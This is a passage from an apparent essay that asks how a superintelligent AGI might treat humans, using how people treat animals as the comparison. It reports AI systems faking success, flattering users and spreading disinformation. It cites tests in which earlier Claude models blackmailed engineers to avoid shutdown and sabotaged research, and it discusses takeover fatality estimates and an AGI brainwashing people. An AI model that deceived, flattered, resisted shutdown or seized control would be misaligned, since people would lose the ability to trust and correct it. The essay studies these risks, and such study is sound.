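| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning an election | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
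| Attracting attention on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were other language models playing people, so real people might have been harder or easier to fool.

*The Hunger Game Debate*, also from 2025, put language models into debates that only one of them could win. The pressure made them treat one another worse and perform worse at the task, and the debates drifted off topic. Feedback from an objective, task-focused judge reduced the bad behaviour.

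Both studies suggest that AI systems compete differently depending on what their audience rewards. But the researchers set up the contests and told or trained the models to win, so the results don't show that AI systems want status.

### Approval and human norms

Approval reward could make an AGI safer. In Byrnes's account, people who want their friends and idols to think well of them learn to follow the norms of those friends and idols. They also form a habit of imagining how they look to others, which he guesses some people do 10,000 times a day. The imagined approval is pleasant, and over time it becomes pride in being, for example, an honest person.

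Pride can motivate people even without a real audience. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out that people can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. Someone who wants to be worthy of a cartoon hero has no reason to manipulate the hero, because the hero doesn't exist. An AGI with this kind of pride might treat people well even if they couldn't reward or punish it.

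### Flattery and brainwashing

The same drive could also make an AGI seek approval by any means. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration than any human can now. The fans might be blissful, but they would have lost control of their own minds.

Simpler AI systems have already learned to win approval by faking success or flattering people. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on approval was enough to produce this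 behavior in both systems, without a humanlike desire to be admired.

Byrnes explains why designers might get flattery when they want honesty. Suppose they make an AGI care about the approval of a man called Hugh. Sometimes Hugh approves because the AGI has been honest, and sometimes because it has only seemed honest. He approves in both cases, so the AGI learns to seek his approval. Seeming honest is probably also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how honest the AGI seems.

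This is why Byrnes would rather base the AGI's pride in honesty on a delight in understanding. Someone who loves wine will tend to admire other wine lovers, and then feel proud to be one. Byrnes still wants real people's approval to play some part because, although it can teach flattery, it can also teach respect for democratic fairness.

### Would pride survive great power?

Byrnes sets out his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might get caught. A superintelligence could make plans with no realistic risk of discovery, and then nothing would hold it back. People also tend to behave erratically or badly when they have unchecked power or no social contact.

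The optimist replies that fear of getting caught is not the main reason for honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he's right. Pride in being honest and correct explains both better than fear does. The optimist also says that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for three decades. That example is debatable because Lee's government held political opponents for years without trial.

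Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. His evidence is mostly introspection, and no human has ever had as much power over others as a superintelligence might. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because they can choose their company. An AGI could likewise avoid its critics and spend its time with people who already adored it.

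The pessimist also imagines an AGI that might never break a social rule but gradually shift the rules towards what it wants. The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. This answer works only if the AGI takes pride in the long-term effects of its actions as well as in its manners.

### Whose norms would it follow?

People want approval from some people more than from others. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, or even enjoy shocking them. An AGI might likewise copy other AGIs and ignore people, or even enjoy shocking them.

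One of his readers gave the example of birds, which have preferences about food and mates, though people don't care whether a bird approves of what they eat. If an AGI saw people in this way, it would not care about our disapproval, and its approval reward would draw it towards whatever other AGIs admired. If they admired cruelty, it would become cruel, even though the reward was meant to make it kind.

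Byrnes replied that programmers would have choices that evolution and parents do not, although nobody can judge these without a much more detailed plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests using software that recognises particular people on video, so that the AGI cares about those people's approval, whereas parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

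This could work at first, but an AGI that spent most of its time with other AGIs might come to admire them too. Someone would also have to choose which people the AGI should admire. If an AGI wanted its owner's approval above all, it would follow the owner's norms, good or bad.

### Pets and zoo animals

An AGI might keep people as possessions without any contest for status. The best-known remark about this is attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Darrach (1970), in *Life* magazine, quoted him as saying that once computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance", and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

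It is unclear whether Minsky stood by this. He later said the same article had misquoted him on another subject, how soon machines would match human intelligence. He was also known for saying outrageous things. The science journalist John Horgan (2026) writes in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate advised him not to use such a remark unless Minsky said it three times.

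In the article, the remark is mainly about dependence. Darrach described computers that run a country's economy or nuclear defences and come to value their own efficiency above their ethical instructions. Minsky said switching off such a system would be like cutting off a country's food supply. On this account, people would lose control because they could no longer manage without the machines, even if the machines meant them no harm.

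In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "zookeeper" scenario in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI might keep them as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums, and doing so would take very little of its resources. Tegmark points out that people design zoos to please people more than pandas, so a human zoo would probably be less pleasant for its occupants than it could be.

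Tegmark's scenario shows that an AI could keep people for only a small benefit, but not that any AI would want to. An AGI that only wanted to look at people might be content with recordings. An AGI would have more reason to keep living people if it wanted to own something rare or enjoyed their company.

A pet usually has a better life than an animal on show, because its owner cares about it as an individual. But its safety depends on finding and keeping such an owner. Although 97% of American pet owners said in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that their pets were part of the family, American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. Many had lost their owners or never had one, and some were very ill.

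### Why a kind master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people should not want to be pets even if their owner is certain to be kind. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which being free means that nobody dominates you. One agent dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them.

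Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked.
2. People could not stop it, because by assumption it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
3. So people would act as they wished only because the superintelligence allowed it.
4. Anyone who lives on those terms is dominated, however kindly the master behaves.

A democratic government also interferes in people's lives, for example by taxing them. Pettit thinks this is compatible with freedom if citizens can challenge the government's decisions. Sparrow adds that citizens' final check is their ability to overthrow the government, and people would have no such check on a superintelligence. A superintelligence might consult everyone and carry out their wishes, but it could stop whenever it chose.

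Sparrow doubts that designers could make a superintelligence incapable of wanting to harm people, or that a system with such a limit would count as a genuine agent. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests turned out to be wrong.

Domination would affect daily life even if the AI was never cruel. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail it with a superintelligence. They would try to please the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners to get fed, and find it hard to make plans without worrying how it would react. An AI that wanted approval could then get plenty of it without brainwashing anyone, but much of the praise would come from fear.

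### Could dependence still be a good life?

Sparrow's argument is about freedom, and a life can be good in other ways. Small children depend completely on their parents, and many are happy. Some adults with severe disabilities rely on carers for almost everything. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter was one of them, argued that dependence is a normal part of human life and nothing to be ashamed of. People who lived under a kind superintelligence might have friends, children, work they enjoyed and excellent health. They might also be safer from one another. Today, a few leaders with nuclear weapons could kill much of humanity, and most people have no say in whether they do. Someone who would die of cancer without the AI's help could reasonably think Pettit's kind of freedom was worth giving up.

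Some philosophers also deny that unused power takes away much freedom. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours, but who hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer argues that if the giant is extremely unlikely to interfere, he hardly reduces his neighbours' freedom.

Pettit has objected to this general view, arguing that if freedom meant only avoiding interference, a prisoner could make himself freer by charming his jailer. The objection is strong when people must flatter a superintelligence to stay safe, but weaker in the case of Kramer's giant, who leaves his neighbours alone whether or not they flatter him.

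A very small risk can also add up. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that the AI's kindness will fail for good. That kindness would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and the law can remove a cruel carer. Nobody could remove a superintelligence, so its kindness would have to be far more reliable than a parent's.

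Sparrow accepts that people might have good reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. That conclusion depends both on the argument about domination and on how much the lost freedom matters compared with the diseases an AI might cure. People who disagree about that comparison could still agree not to give up control while they can't tell whether the AI would be kind.

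## How well does the human record predict an AGI amid abundance?

People would have little to fear from an AGI that cared about them deeply, however rich it became, and much to fear from one that didn't care about them at all. The comparison with animals is most useful for an AGI somewhere in between, because people care about animals, but often not enough to give up a lion hunt or an experiment.

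### What abundance changes

An agent that weighs up its options will harm someone when

*G* > *wH* + *C*.

Here *G* is how much more the agent gains from the harm than from its best harmless alternative. *H* is the harm to the victim, *w* is the weight the agent gives to that harm, and *C* is the other downsides for the agent, such as effort, expense or the risk of punishment.

Part of the gain may meet a material need, and the rest is knowledge, esteem or pleasure. Abundance removes the material part and leaves the rest. It may also lower *C*, since rich people hardly notice expenses that would ruin a poor person. The table uses invented values to show two hunters before and after they become rich.

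| | Gain from food | Gain from pleasure and esteem | *wH* | *C* | Does he hunt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager who needs meat | 40 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes (45 > 25) |
| The same man, now rich | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No (5 < 15) |
| Clerk who dreams of a lion's head | 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 | No (20 < 25) |
| The same man, now rich | 0 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Yes (20 > 15) |

As people get richer, someone who hunts for food can stop because he can buy meat, while someone who wants to hunt for sport can start because he can now afford it, even if neither has changed his mind about animals. This is one reason harm to animals has not simply declined as societies have grown richer.

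For an AGI much stronger than people, *C* could be close to zero, because harming them would take little effort and nobody could punish it. Its behaviour would then depend on what it wanted from people and on *w*. But abundance could reduce *G* by making harmless alternatives easier to obtain.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Most of the debate about AI and human extinction concerns people who are simply in the way. A superintelligence might want to surround the Sun with solar collectors, for example, which would leave the Earth dark and frozen. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*r*², where *r* is its radius of 6,400 km. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, which is 150 million km, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The share that reaches the Earth is therefore

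π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than a billionth.

In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano based a hopeful argument on sacrifices of this size. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by one part in a trillion to one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they don't believe in. In terms of the harm condition, *G* is so small that almost any positive *w* would outweigh it. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that built it, since minds tend to have messy preferences.

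In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth its sunlight just because there is plenty elsewhere. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Nor could people count on buying the sunlight, because they would have to use it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that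 falls on the Earth alone.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that *G* is tiny but disagree about whether *w* is likely to be zero, in which case even a tiny gain is enough. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it safe altogether. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about *something like* humans, but he expects it to build an improved version instead. He also points out that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and that those that remain are there because people like them. People no longer worked horses to exhaustion, but they also bred far fewer of them.

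Another difficulty is that a billionth of an enormous total can be a lot. Suppose an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and that sparing the Earth would delay it enough to lose one. If each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the one before, losing the last one would make little difference to it. If every galaxy mattered equally, it would give up a galaxy's worth of whatever it wanted, and a slight concern for people might not outweigh that. So the argument that an AI would spare people because it would lose so little works best for an AI whose desires can be largely satisfied, as many human desires can.

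More recently, Ryan Greenblatt put rough numbers on these questions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs with unintended goals have already seized power. He thinks it about 85% likely that such AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to keeping people alive. That leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and suffices. After adding other causes of death, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, arguing that if developers could instil that much concern, the AIs would probably not have seized power. These are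 guesses, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

Many of the deaths in these forecasts would come before abundance. Christiano considers a war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that paused to protect people could lose to one that didn't. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, despite his argument about the resources needed to spare people. An AI fighting for survival has a material need, so it might kill people it would have spared a century later.

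### When people are what the AGI wants

The argument that an agent will spare others when doing so takes little sacrifice is much weaker when the agent gains something from the victims themselves. A builder can save a badger's home by moving a road a few metres, but a trophy hunter who spares a lion gives up everything he wanted from the hunt.

The human record is good evidence on this point. People spend far more than a trillionth of their income on animals, as Christiano's argument would predict, and they rarely destroy a species to save a few dollars. But people also keep elephants in zoos and infect monkeys with diseases. Slight concern seems to protect animals that are in the way more reliably than it does animals that people want to use.

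Greenblatt estimates about an 8% chance that AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them without consent will cause many deaths, and a 4% chance that they will cause extinction. He considers such wishes unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive today. But his estimates are for misaligned AIs in general, and a humanlike AGI would be more likely to take an interest in people. His figures also leave out people it kept alive in captivity.

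### A few hunters, or a million copies

Most people never shoot a lion or operate on a monkey. Recorded trade in trophies of protected species is only about three trophies a year per million people, so an AGI modelled on a typical person would probably not be a trophy hunter.

Many more people tolerate harm to animals than inflict it. Voters fund animal research through their taxes and leave most hunting legal. Few people harm animals for knowledge, partly because few have jobs that involve it. When volunteers had the chance in Bègue and Vezirian's fish experiment, about half gave every dose of the drug. An AGI with a typical person's attitudes and its own laboratory might behave more like a scientist who experiments on animals than like a taxpayer who only funds the experiments.

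Harmful interests would also be distributed differently among copied AGIs than among people. Suppose that one mind in a thousand has a harmful interest, such as a wish to see how people behave in isolation. A million varied minds would almost certainly include between 900 and 1,100 with that interest. If a developer instead builds one mind at random from the same range and copies it a million times, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the copies has the interest and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but copying replaces a near-certain small problem with a small chance of a catastrophe.

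Copying makes testing more powerful. A test that detects nine out of ten harmful minds would still miss about 100 in the varied population, but if the copied mind passes it, the chance of a catastrophe falls from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand. However, copying would also remove disagreement, which has been an important protection in human history. Bear-baiting ended because some people objected to what others enjoyed. If a million identical AGIs were all curious in the same harmful way, none of them would object.

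Real AGIs would probably fall between these extremes. If ten developers each independently built a mind with a 0.1% chance of having the interest, the chance that at least one mind had it would be about 1% (1 − 0.999¹⁰). Copies of one system can also behave differently when they have different instructions or experiences.

### Choosing a mind's values

Nobody designed human beings, but developers can try to decide what an AGI will care about, and can leave out drives such as spite if they know how. Some developers already write down the character they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on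 which description of their intended behaviour they were trained on first.

The difficulty is that developers train an AI in some situations and use it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of training:

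- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%.
- When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But training on situations so close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in broader audits.
- Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data. They also did better in a broader audit.
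- Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour often carries over better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. They think the original failures occurred because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when the model had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

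This matters because developers can't test an AI under real abundance. They can tell it that it has unlimited resources and that nobody can stop it, but by the time this is true, it will be too late to correct a mistake. An AGI in that position would be further from its training than Claude was in the blackmail tests. It might follow the principles it had learned or fall back on human habits, including how people treat animals.

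Good values might also fade with further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training a model on 3,000 artificial documents about compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for models trained on instructions and answers, and it also became more compassionate towards people. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues measured lasted through later reinforcement learning, so fading is not inevitable, but developers would have to check for it.

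### What AI models have learned about animals

Language models learn from human writing that includes both Francione's arguments and hunters' memoirs. They could learn the ethics that people profess, the behaviour people tolerate, or both.

Models seem to have learned both human concern for animals and human acceptance of harming them. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested them on statements that treat animals as less important because of their species. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. The share classified as wrong was lowest for statements about eating meat, at 28%, and highest for those about fur, at 49%.

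Actions are better evidence than opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for tourists. One user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Other scenarios offered a cockfight in Manila, a marine park in Orlando and camel rides in Morocco. An agent choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two avoided it 19% of the time.

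These scores exaggerate the models' indifference, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to match the request most closely. A human travel agent might also have booked the bullfight, but nobody has yet run the same test on people. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about people, animals and places, the share of harmless choices rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

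The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided the Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (rank correlation 0.58, across only 13 scenarios). So they may have learned which cruelties people already criticise, rather than a general principle about animals. An AGI that learned ethics this way would be a poor judge of practices nobody had yet written about, such as its own experiments on people.

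### Paying to avoid an animal

The closest existing test of the harm condition is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game in which nine models directed tractors that collected corn from a field. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel, or leave the pasture for more. Each tractor started with enough fuel to collect the whole harvest without hitting anything. One version of the briefing listed morality among the things that counted towards the score, without defining it or mentioning animals, and the other left morality out.

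| Model | Animals driven over, morality in the briefing | Animals driven over, no mention of morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models could follow the game, since they avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor. The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8% of animals when its briefing included morality, but a technical fault spoiled its comparison. Sparing animals also didn't prevent a good harvest, since GPT-5.6 Terra spared almost every animal under the first briefing and brought in the largest harvest of its own crops.

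As the condition predicts, Sonnet 5 drove over more animals when avoiding them took more fuel, from 17% at 1 extra unit to 38.7% at 8. About a fifth of the detours took no extra fuel, but some models still drove over animals instead of taking them. Their messages suggested nonchalance rather than cruelty.

In the game, the same model gave animals a good deal of weight under one briefing and almost none under another. Haiku reasoned that a pig was a living creature when morality was part of the score, and that it was "just an obstacle" when it wasn't. Even four lines about how the tractor worked, with no mention of animals, raised Sonnet's rate from about 3% to 18%. People are inconsistent in a similar way when they love a dog and never think about a laboratory mouse. This inconsistency is a problem for the hope that slight concern would protect people, because that hope depends on *w* being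 a fixed property of an AI, small but always present.

The game has limits. Some models remarked that it was only a simulation, and the briefing without morality told them to care about crops and teamwork. None of them had anything to learn or enjoy by hitting a pig, so the game measures indifference, not curiosity or a taste for sport. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are property. The results also may not carry over to humans, because most models' training gives far more attention to human welfare than to the welfare of wild animals.

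### Arguing with an AGI

People could also try to persuade an AGI, which no animal could do with its captors. Speech gave human victims such as Ota Benga limited protection, mainly when they had powerful allies. Still, developers can train an AGI to give weight to people's objections.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that this would be enough if the gap in intelligence were very large. His *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* includes short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have made to serve them. In one, the ants wanted protection, so the humans love killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to enjoy spearing them. Some anteaters eat many ants before they are speared, which saddens everyone. The ants cannot object because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

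The anteater farms resemble the rearing of pheasants for sport, and only a species with resources to spare could run them. The harm comes from a drive that the ants chose for their own protection, so being able to choose an AGI's drives is less reassuring than it sounds. Abundance makes the problem worse because it lets people create the situations they enjoy instead of waiting for them.

Other memoirs describe humans who obey stricter rules. Some are allowed to do only what ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies die. Others treat the Ant Hill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, but never let the ants live any other way. In the last memoir, a council debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants off at close to the speed of light.

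Conitzer admits that the analogy is strained. Ants and humans both evolved, whereas people would build an AI. People also have language and science, so they might be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough help, though he sees no reason to be confident of this. He suspects that many safety researchers have a more modest AI in mind. People could explain what hurt them to an AGI only somewhat smarter than they are, and notice if it started the equivalent of an anteater farm, but if the gap in intelligence were as large as the one between people and ants, they might never learn that they were part of an experiment.
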